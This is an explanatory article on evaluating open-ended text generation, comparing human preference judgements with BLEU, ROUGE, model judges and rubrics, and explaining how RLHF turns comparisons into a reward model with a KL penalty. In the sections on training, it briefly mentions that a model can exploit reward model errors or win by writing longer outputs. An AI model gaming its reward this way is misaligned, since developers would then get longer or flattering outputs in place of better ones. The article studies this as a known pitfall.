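# Human preference judgements versus automatic text metrics: the evidence from reinforcement learning from human feedback

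## Tasks without a correct answer, and how their outputs are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they choose. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still a standard stage in building language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers use it mostly for tasks such as summarising, advising or telling a story, which have no correct answer to check against. Researchers had long relied on automatic formulas to score such tasks. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, compare a model's text with one that a person wrote.

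An arithmetic problem such as 17 × 24 has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program that sorts a list comes close to this. A programmer can write unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and a computer can then mark any number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that training by automatic checks of this sort is only useful where a verifiable ground truth exists. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example where none does. Two chatbots were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Each wrote a competent one, and only a reader's judgement can rank one above the other.

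A summary is nearer to the poem than to the sum. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, print a post from the forum site Reddit by a 20-year-old man who wants advice. Tomorrow he has the first date of his life; he had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, the weather is not good enough for swimming, and he is nervous and excited. Three short summaries go with the post:

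- The man's own summary mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach, and being "terrified", and asks what to bring and what to do.
- A model that had learned only by imitating such summaries wrote that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asked the same two questions.
- A model that had gone through RLHF wrote that he is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first ever date, would like tips on what to do and bring, and is a bit nervous and excited. It ended with a thank-you.

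Any of the three summaries would do, but they aren't equally good. The man's own could suggest someone dating again after a break-up, which isn't what the post describes. The imitation model's summary omits that this is a first date, which is why he is asking. The RLHF model's summary includes that and his mood, but omits how the two met and uses a word on thanks. People could disagree about how much each fault matters. The instructions to raters listed six qualities in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and warned that no firm rule settles the trade-offs. Tasks like this, where many different outputs can be equally good, are called open-ended generation, whether the output is text, images or behaviour.

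### Ways of scoring an output

The cheapest approach compares the output with a reference, an example output that a person has usually written. Overlap metrics do this by formula. BLEU, which comes from translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count the words and word sequences that the output and the reference share. If the man's own summary is the reference, an overlap metric gives the imitation model's version credit for the four-word sequence "going to the beach", and the RLHF model's version credit for "to the beach" and "what to do". The imitation model's version also loses credit for omitting "first", but no more than for omitting "terrified".

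A learned metric replaces the formula with a model trained on human quality ratings. COMET, a common example for translation, still uses a reference, but it can give credit for a different wording of the same content.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. In a typical set-up, described by Han and Kim (2026) in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the judge reads a request and two unlabelled responses, writes a brief justification, and ends with A, B or tie. Han and Kim ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, because the order alone can change the verdict. Their five judges gave consistent answers across the two orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons.

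A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which a person or a model marks an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for a few dimensions, such as accuracy and coverage. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as, for the beach post, whether the summary mentions a first date and whether it asks for advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, also used rubric marks to train models in medicine and science, on questions where a right-or-wrong check does not capture what makes an answer good.

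People can also score outputs directly. In a human rating, a rater gives a single output a mark. Stiennon and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and a summary that stated anything absent from the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. In a human comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one, which is called a preference judgement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, had specialists compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, and one comparison took more than an hour on average. A preference judgement is purely relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is better than the alternative but may still be wrong.

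### RLHF in three steps

RLHF turns human comparisons into a training signal. The version that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries goes like this:

1. Start from a model that can already do the task passably, usually because it has learned to imitate example outputs. Collect pairs of outputs for the same request, and have raters pick the better one in each pair.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, on those choices, so that it gives any output a score and scores the kind of output raters prefer more highly.
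3. Have the first model write new outputs, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Then, if the budget allows, collect new comparisons and go round again.

A reward model is used because people cannot score every output. The team released about 65,000 human comparisons, but the model wrote a million summaries in each main training run, and every summary needed a score. Models trained with RLHF are usually compared with a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate example outputs. Imitation teaches a model to reproduce a particular text, good or bad, while RLHF gives it information about which of two whole answers is better. According to Lambert, developers now use both, and add another kind of reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks for mathematics, code and other work that has a ground truth.

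### Testing a scoring method

Researchers nearly always test a scoring method for open-ended tasks by checking how well it agrees with human judgements. They apply the method to outputs that people have already judged, then compare the two sets of results.

When outputs are compared in pairs, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two judges, human or automatic, choose the same output. Choosing at random gives 50%, so 60% is a weak result and 50% means the method carries no information about people's choices. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that raw agreement can make judgements look more reliable than they are, and recommends statistics that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common one, is 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement. When chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

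When the judgements are scores instead of choices, researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 (the method reverses people's order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order, or a perfect straight-line fit, depending on the formula). The result depends heavily on what is correlated, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the two standard calculations. The item-level calculation shows how well the method judges single outputs. For each request, it correlates the method's scores for the various systems' outputs with people's scores for the same outputs, then averages the correlations over all requests. The system-level calculation shows how well the method judges which system is better overall. It averages each system's scores over all requests, then correlates the averages.

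A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that systems A and B each summarise the same 1,000 posts, and that both raters and a metric pick a winner for every post:

| | Metric scores A higher | Metric scores B higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer A | 330 | 270 | 600 |
| Raters prefer B | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 posts, raters prefer A on 600 and the metric favours A on 550, so the metric ranks the systems correctly. But it agrees with the raters on only 510 posts (51%): 330 where both favour A and 180 where both favour B. The metric is responding to some feature that is more common in A's summaries but is unrelated to which summary is better for a given post. Someone choosing between A and B could still use the metric if they had plenty of posts (with 25 posts drawn at random, it would favour the wrong system about three times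 in ten). It would be a poor training signal, because training rewards individual outputs, and this metric would reward them for having the feature.

Real results partly follow this pattern. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites research from 2017 in which automatic metrics did better on whole systems than on single sentences. Han and Kim tested their five model judges on 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. On single comparisons, the judges' agreement with voters was low (kappa of 0.05 to 0.30), though every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Two of the judges still ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, which means they put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the right order. A third judge's correlation was only 0.17, or 21 of 36 pairs. A judge that agrees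 weakly with voters on single comparisons may or may not rank systems well.

System-level correlations should also be read alongside the number of systems compared. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports a perfect system-level correlation between BLEU and human judgement for both tasks in Indian languages. The correlations in that comparison take only the few values possible with three or four systems, and with three systems a random ordering would match the human ranking one time in six.

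Agreement rates also depend on which outputs are compared. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge matched people's choice on 72.4% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. When the judge's scores for the two outputs differed by less than two points, agreement fell to 46.7%, close to chance. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts also agreed less with one another and with automatic evaluators when the systems were close in quality. The same evaluation method can therefore look strong on easy pairs and weak on hard ones.

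### Why nothing reaches 100%

Raters disagree with each other, which limits how well any method can match them. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters, who agreed with one another on 72% of training pairs. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' choices from 72% to 77%, which suggests that part of the disagreement was individual error that averages out.

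*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of research reports, and calls this a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices. That bound is a little too strict, because a model can match a single rater more often than two raters match each other. Suppose each rater independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, on every pair. Two raters then agree on about 72% of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²), but a method that always picked the better summary would match any one rater on 83%. If raters instead all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, with the same 72% agreement overall, the limit is 72%. The real ceiling for matching a single rater probably lies between the two figures. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives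 two ceilings for correlations, one for a method as good as a typical rater and a higher one for a method free of rater noise.

Either way, the human figure is the one to read a result against. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which sounds poor until one learns that the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. (Both figures give half credit when one judge declares a tie and the other does not, so they are not quite comparable with the rates above.)

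Two competent readers can disagree without either being wrong, because they may want different things from the same text. A majority vote hides that difference. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law and regulation (a kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35), and carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Two claims

The case for RLHF on open-ended tasks contains two claims that need to be examined separately. The first is that training on preferences improves a model's outputs, and the second is that people's preference judgements measure quality better than automatic metrics do.

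Whether preference training improves summaries is a separate question from whether human comparisons measure quality better than ROUGE. Preference training might improve summaries even if ROUGE measured the improvement just as well. Training on human comparisons could also fail even if they were the best available measure of quality, because the reward model might predict them poorly or the training might exploit the model's errors.

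Stiennon and colleagues measure a model's quality as the percentage of its summaries that people prefer to the reference, and many later studies use a similar win rate. A rise in that number shows that the model produces more of what raters choose. Calling the rise an improvement in quality assumes that raters' choices track quality. If raters favour longer summaries even when they are no better, for example, a model can learn to write longer summaries in training and then score higher in the evaluation because of their length.

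Researchers can make the evaluation somewhat less circular by using judges who did not contribute to the training data, holding length constant, or asking narrower questions, such as whether every statement in the summary appears in the post. The last method comes closest to a ground truth, but it covers only one part of what makes a summary good.

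## How BLEU and ROUGE compute a score, and what they miss

BLEU and ROUGE exist because human evaluation is slow. Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 so that people building translation systems could check each small change without hiring readers again. Lin published *ROUGE*, the equivalent for summaries, in 2004. Lin estimated that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of the summarisation contests of the time would take more than 3,000 hours. The U in both names stands for "understudy", because the formula stands in for a human judge.

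### The BLEU formula

BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference. Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man" and a system produces "the the the the the". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so plain precision would be 5/5. BLEU therefore clips the count: a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, here twice, and precision falls to 2/5. (With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.) BLEU does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

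pₙ = clipped matches of n-word sequences ÷ all n-word sequences in the output

Precision alone would favour very short outputs. "The dog" contains nothing that the reference lacks, so it would get full marks. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For "the dog", c is 2 and r is 5, which gives a penalty of 0.22. The usual score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

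BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In their 2006 critique, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn work through a real machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami. Counting punctuation marks as words, 15 of its 18 words occur in at least one of four references, as do 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. One reference is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is about 0.42 out of 1.

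BLEU multiplies its precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. It normally avoids this by adding up matches over an entire test set before dividing. Scoring single sentences usually requires adding a small constant to keep the score above zero.

### The ROUGE formulas

ROUGE is a family of measures. ROUGE-N turns BLEU's fraction round and measures recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that the output contains:

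ROUGE-N = matching n-word sequences ÷ all n-word sequences in the reference

Recall suits summaries because the main worry is that they leave something out. Recall can also reward padding, but that mattered less in contests that set a length for every summary.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If the reference has m words and the output has n, then recall R is LCS/m and precision P is LCS/n. The score combines them:

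ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

A larger β gives recall more weight, and in the contests β was so large that only recall counted. Lin illustrates the purpose of ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word sequence with it, "the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. With β at 1, the first gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.75 and the second gets 0.5.

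### A worked example

Here are three outputs scored against "the dog bit the man":

| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L | BLEU on one- and two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| the dog bites the man | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| a hound attacked him | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first output reverses who bit whom. It contains all five words of the reference, so ROUGE-1 recall is 5/5. It also contains three of the reference's four two-word sequences ("the dog", "bit the" and "the man"), so ROUGE-2 is 3/4. The longest common subsequence is "the bit the", so ROUGE-L is 3/5. For BLEU, the one-word and two-word precisions are 1 and 0.75. There is no brevity penalty, so the score is their geometric mean, √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

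The second output only changes the tense, yet three of the four measures score it lower than the reversal. The third is a fair paraphrase but scores zero on all four. Standard BLEU, which uses sequences of up to four words, gives all three outputs zero because none shares a three-word sequence with the reference.

### Where the scores go wrong

The paraphrase gets a low score because there are many good outputs and only one reference. This matters more in dialogue than in translation, because a person answering a friend has far more freedom than a translator. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. In the reference reply, the other person declines and proposes something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0.

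Lin found that adding references raised ROUGE's correlation with human scores, but often by only a few hundredths. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) compared datasets of sentences about restaurants and hotels. Metrics did best on the dataset with two references per item, rather than on the two datasets with more than five. One explanation they offer is that with many references, almost any output matches one of them.

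A second weakness is that neither formula takes the source text as an input. If a summary contains a word that the reference lacks, the score is the same whether that word is an invented fact or a true detail that the reference omitted. In dialogue, the missing input is the conversation so far. Liu and colleagues describe a Twitter exchange in which someone has never felt sadder, and the proposed reply is "i'm just so happy for you". Human raters marked it down, but BLEU on single words and several measures of word similarity scored it much higher. Novikova and colleagues show the opposite error. A system that had to say that a hotel called the Donatello has internet access wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". People gave this 6 out of 6. Overlap metrics, rescaled to the same range, averaged 1.4. A similarity measure that compared the sentence with the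 source data instead of the references gave it 5.

Overlap metrics also count every word equally. Take the reference "the drug did not cause harm". Leaving out "not" reverses the meaning, while replacing "harm" with "damage" changes almost nothing. Both versions score 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L because each keeps five of the six words. In the Miami sentence, three words matched nothing in any reference, including "when" and "taken". Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that replacing these two with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score.

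BLEU also constrains word order only weakly. The Miami sentence can be cut into eight pieces at the points where two neighbouring words don't form a pair found in a reference. Shuffling the pieces cannot reduce the number of matches, so at least 8! = 40,320 arrangements get a similar score. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Callison-Burch and colleagues concede that fewer such arrangements are possible as an output approaches an exact copy of a reference. But a translation can improve without getting closer to one particular reference.

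### Bad references

Both formulas treat the reference as the ideal output, but some references are poor. In the restaurant data that Novikova and colleagues used, one crowdworker's reference reads "Fifth Floor does not allow childs". A system that learned to write "childs" would get credit for the match.

Stiennon and colleagues found a more serious case in CNN/Daily Mail, a standard set of news articles for testing summarisers. Its references are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published with their articles. Raters gave these highlights an average of 5.54 for overall quality on the 7-point scale, and gave a trivial alternative, the first three sentences of each article, an average of 6.23.

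Much of that gap came from length. The opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314, and longer summaries cover more. Using a linear fit of ratings against length, the researchers estimated that the opening sentences would score 5.68 at 314 characters. This removes about four-fifths of their advantage, but the highlights still don't score higher.

The team suspected that the raters had made mistakes, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of these, the rater had put the opening sentences at least three points higher. (The highlights won by a similar margin in only 7.) The raters' explanations made sense:

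- 13 of the 20 highlights omitted a key point of the article. Editors often wrote highlights for someone who had already seen the headline, and the collection doesn't include headlines.
- 10 of the 20 contained information that was not in the article at all, which a rater with only the article in front of them would take for invention.

The two counts add up to more than 20 because some highlights had both faults. Leaving out these 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about 0.5 points, so a minority of bad references accounted for much of the difference.

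A summariser that reproduced the reference highlights exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score and a human rating of 5.54. T5, a Google model trained to imitate the highlights, got 5.92 from the same raters with summaries of almost the same length, though its ROUGE-1 score was only 43.5 out of 100. A higher ROUGE score can therefore go with a lower human rating at the top of the scale. Better references may fix this, since the formula can be used with any reference.

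### Tests against human ratings

Early tests of both metrics were encouraging. Papineni and colleagues showed that BLEU ranked five Chinese–English translation systems much as people did. Lin compared ROUGE with human scores from three years of summarisation contests. All 17 versions of ROUGE reached a system-level correlation of at least 0.95 for 14 systems that summarised single documents in about 100 words in 2002. Results were less consistent when systems summarised several documents together. For 100-word summaries of this kind, ROUGE-L's correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

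The human scores in those contests, however, measured only how much of the content of one human-written summary the system's summary covered. The high correlations therefore show that shared words are a good proxy for shared content, but not that ROUGE tracks readability or accuracy, or that it fairly scores a summary whose content is different but equally sensible.

Callison-Burch and colleagues found the first prominent failure of BLEU in a 2005 translation contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. Two judges marked each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning it expressed. The Arabic–English entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across the seven entries that the researchers plotted, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores. Without the entry that people ranked first, it accounted for 87%.

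The odd entry was only partly automatic. English speakers had chosen between alternative machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. One of its sentences has "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference has "meddling". People scored the sentence 5 and 4 for adequacy, but neither substitution adds to its BLEU score. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and their builders had tuned most of them to maximise BLEU.

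Because one unusual entry is weak evidence, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test. They compared Systran, a commercial translator that used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French–English translation. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the data to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score would predict. The researchers still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design, but advised against using it to compare systems that work in very different ways.

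A supervised baseline tends to pick up the references' wording, while a model trained with RLHF on human preferences has less reason to keep it. An overlap metric is likely to favour the baseline for that reason alone.

Liu and colleagues tested dialogue, where the number of valid outputs is largest. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one drawn at random, three from different models and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. These are the item-level rank correlations with the remaining 23:

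| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The Ubuntu correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L do not differ reliably from zero, and neither does the Twitter correlation for ROUGE-L. The last row somewhat overstates how well people do, because it compares the averages of two groups, and a single rater would do worse. The gap between people and the metrics is still very large, even though the replies ranged from random to human-written, which should have made the test easy.

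Even the modest Twitter correlation depended partly on punctuation and very common words such as "the". When the researchers removed them, the correlation for BLEU on sequences of up to two words fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU on single words was also about 40% lower for replies whose length differed from the reference's by more than about six words, although people rated those replies nearly as highly as the rest.

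In a broader study, Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics on 2,460 sentences that three systems had generated from data about restaurants and hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. No metric reached even a moderate item-level correlation with their ratings. The best overlap metric, BLEU on single words, reached 0.30. The highest positive correlation for any metric was 0.33, for the number of words in the sentence. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, but that hardly explains correlations this weak.

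The same study found that metrics did better at the system level, but the evidence is limited because each dataset had only two systems to compare. In all three datasets, overlap metrics gave the higher score to the system that people found more informative, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, as its inventors had proposed. It did not support using BLEU for other tasks, for testing scientific hypotheses or for judging individual texts. RLHF would need a metric that can judge individual texts.

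Despite these findings, metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are still the most common way to evaluate generated text, according to Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. As evidence that these metrics correlate poorly with human judgement, they cite work from 2006 and 2017, when systems were far weaker than today's. There is good reason to expect the metrics to do worse on modern text.

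### Weak systems and strong ones

Novikova and colleagues found that overlap metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 among sentences that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness. Among average and good sentences, the best correlation barely reached 0.2. Narrowing the range of quality reduces any correlation, but the range in the bad group was also very narrow, so this can't fully explain the difference. People rated 79% of the sentences as good (5 or 6) for informativeness, and no more than 7% as bad on any of the three scales.

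The likely reason is that bad outputs fail in ways that reduce word overlap. One system, asked to report that it had found no suitable restaurant, repeated "i but" over and over. No sensible reference contains that, so every overlap metric gives it a low score. Two good outputs both have the right content in fluent English, and the difference in quality may be a misplaced emphasis or one wrong detail. Such flaws involve few words, so a difference in overlap mostly reflects which output happened to use the reference's phrasing.

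A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of two independent parts, the output's quality and its luck with wording, which have standard deviations q and w across outputs. The correlation between score and quality is then q/√(q² + w²). When q is twice w, the correlation is 0.89. If the systems improve and their outputs become closer in quality, so that q is half of w, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric hasn't changed.

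Averaging over many outputs reduces the part that is luck, but not a consistent difference in style, such as Systran's.

A test that mixes weak and strong systems can hide a metric's failure to rank the strong ones. Suppose nine good systems have metric scores unrelated to their human scores, and a tenth system scores ten standard deviations below their average on both measures. The system-level correlation over all ten is 0.91, even though the metric is useless for choosing among the nine good systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that real tests of translation metrics are highly sensitive to such outliers, which often lead to false confidence in a metric. They propose comparing systems in pairs to find how large a gain in the metric has to be before it can be trusted. Their method counts how often a gain is accepted when people find no significant difference,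 and how often one is dismissed when they do.

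## How human comparisons become a reward

Stiennon and colleagues documented every stage of RLHF for their Reddit summaries, from collecting the comparisons to training against the reward model.

### Collecting the comparisons

For each post, the team collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, the supervised baseline and the person who wrote the post. A rater first read two of the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The rater then read the post and used a 9-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The team trained the reward model only on which summary the rater preferred.

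Raters could instead give each summary a numerical score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) decided against scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project, because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Their raters picked the best of four outputs.

One problem with marks is that people use the same scale differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the outputs of eight systems, and their average marks were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. A 4 was well above the first rater's average but slightly below the second's. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.014, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A comparison avoids this problem because a generous rater is generous to both outputs.

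The best-controlled evidence for comparisons comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by giving them marks. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from marks (0.697). Rankings from comparisons still agreed more closely when the researchers equalised the number of comparisons and marks. Without that check, the gap could have arisen solely because each expert made 612 comparisons but gave only 50 marks for each aspect of quality. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found higher agreement when people judged translations side by side, although simple ranking produced more ties.

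Other evidence favours ratings over comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5 and 14 others compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement among raters was almost identical in the two groups (alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons). Adjusting for each rater's average and spread raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, a correction that can't be made for comparisons. Students who saw an item twice were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reward models also learned better from the adjusted ratings, though this was measured by closeness to a reference translation, which is a doubtful measure of quality. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement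 Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), criticised "blanket statements" in favour of comparisons.

The format can also change what people judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected marks for responses shown singly and for the same responses shown in pairs. The two sets of marks implied different results on 58% of 500 pairs, perhaps partly because of ties. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when models are the judges, comparison can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style. Comparisons seem somewhat more consistent on subjective work, but raters can still consistently judge the wrong thing. Some developers collect both kinds of judgement. In the evaluations that *Command A* (2025) describes, raters mark each response from 1 to 5 and then say which is better, and by how much.

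### From choices to scores

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised baseline, with a new final layer that outputs a single number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces this loss:

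loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that raters would choose summary A over summary B 73% of the time. Here is what happens at three possible gaps between the scores, using natural logarithms:

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
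| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where the prediction matches the raters. Disagreement between raters is therefore useful, because it determines how large the gap should be. Without it, yes-or-no choices could be used to rank the responses but not to work out how far apart their rewards should be.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the average score of the reference summaries to 0. Raters compared only summaries of the same post, so their choices don't determine whether a good summary of one post should outscore a good summary of another. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues needed marks as well as comparisons to place different kinds of painting on one scale.

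Bradley-Terry assumes that raters judge quality on a single scale, which can fail when developers pool choices from several raters. Suppose one rater ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and the best fit gives all three stories the same score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and suggest models that predict preferences without assuming a single scale.

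The pairwise loss can be useful even when people have rated summaries individually. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained reward models on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Training the models to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating generally worked better than training them to predict the ratings.

### Training against the score

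In the reinforcement learning step, Stiennon and colleagues did not use the reward model's raw score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives that summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability the supervised baseline gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), averaged over the trained model's own summaries, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the baseline. If training makes a summary ten times as likely and β is 0.05, the value they used, the penalty is 0.05 × 2.30, or about 0.12.

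Their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ended with a KL divergence of 14. A typical summary had therefore become about a million times as likely as before (e^14 ≈ 1.2 million). The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that the model writes one at a time, so a millionfold increase over 48 tokens, the maximum length, is an increase of about a third per token.

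The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of summary every time. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, since scores for very different text may be meaningless and the model could learn to exploit them. In another task, Ziegler and colleagues had raters judge only whether a story's continuation was happy or vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

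Mathematically, the ideal result of this training is a reweighted version of the starting model:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

When β is 1, scoring one point higher than another output multiplies an output's likelihood relative to the other by 2.7. When β is 0.05, the factor is almost 500 million, so the penalty permits very large changes and the outcome depends partly on when training stops. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the ideal result for a small test task and found that a training run of their usual length fell well short of it.

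### Best-of-N

A reward model can also improve outputs without any further training. In best-of-N, the supervised baseline writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest scorer. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the baseline is:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

An output that scores higher than a share u of the baseline's outputs is selected only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be that output, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula.

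The result is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Matching the RLHF model's 14 would take about 3 million draws per summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further. The practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that the finished model writes one summary instead of hundreds.

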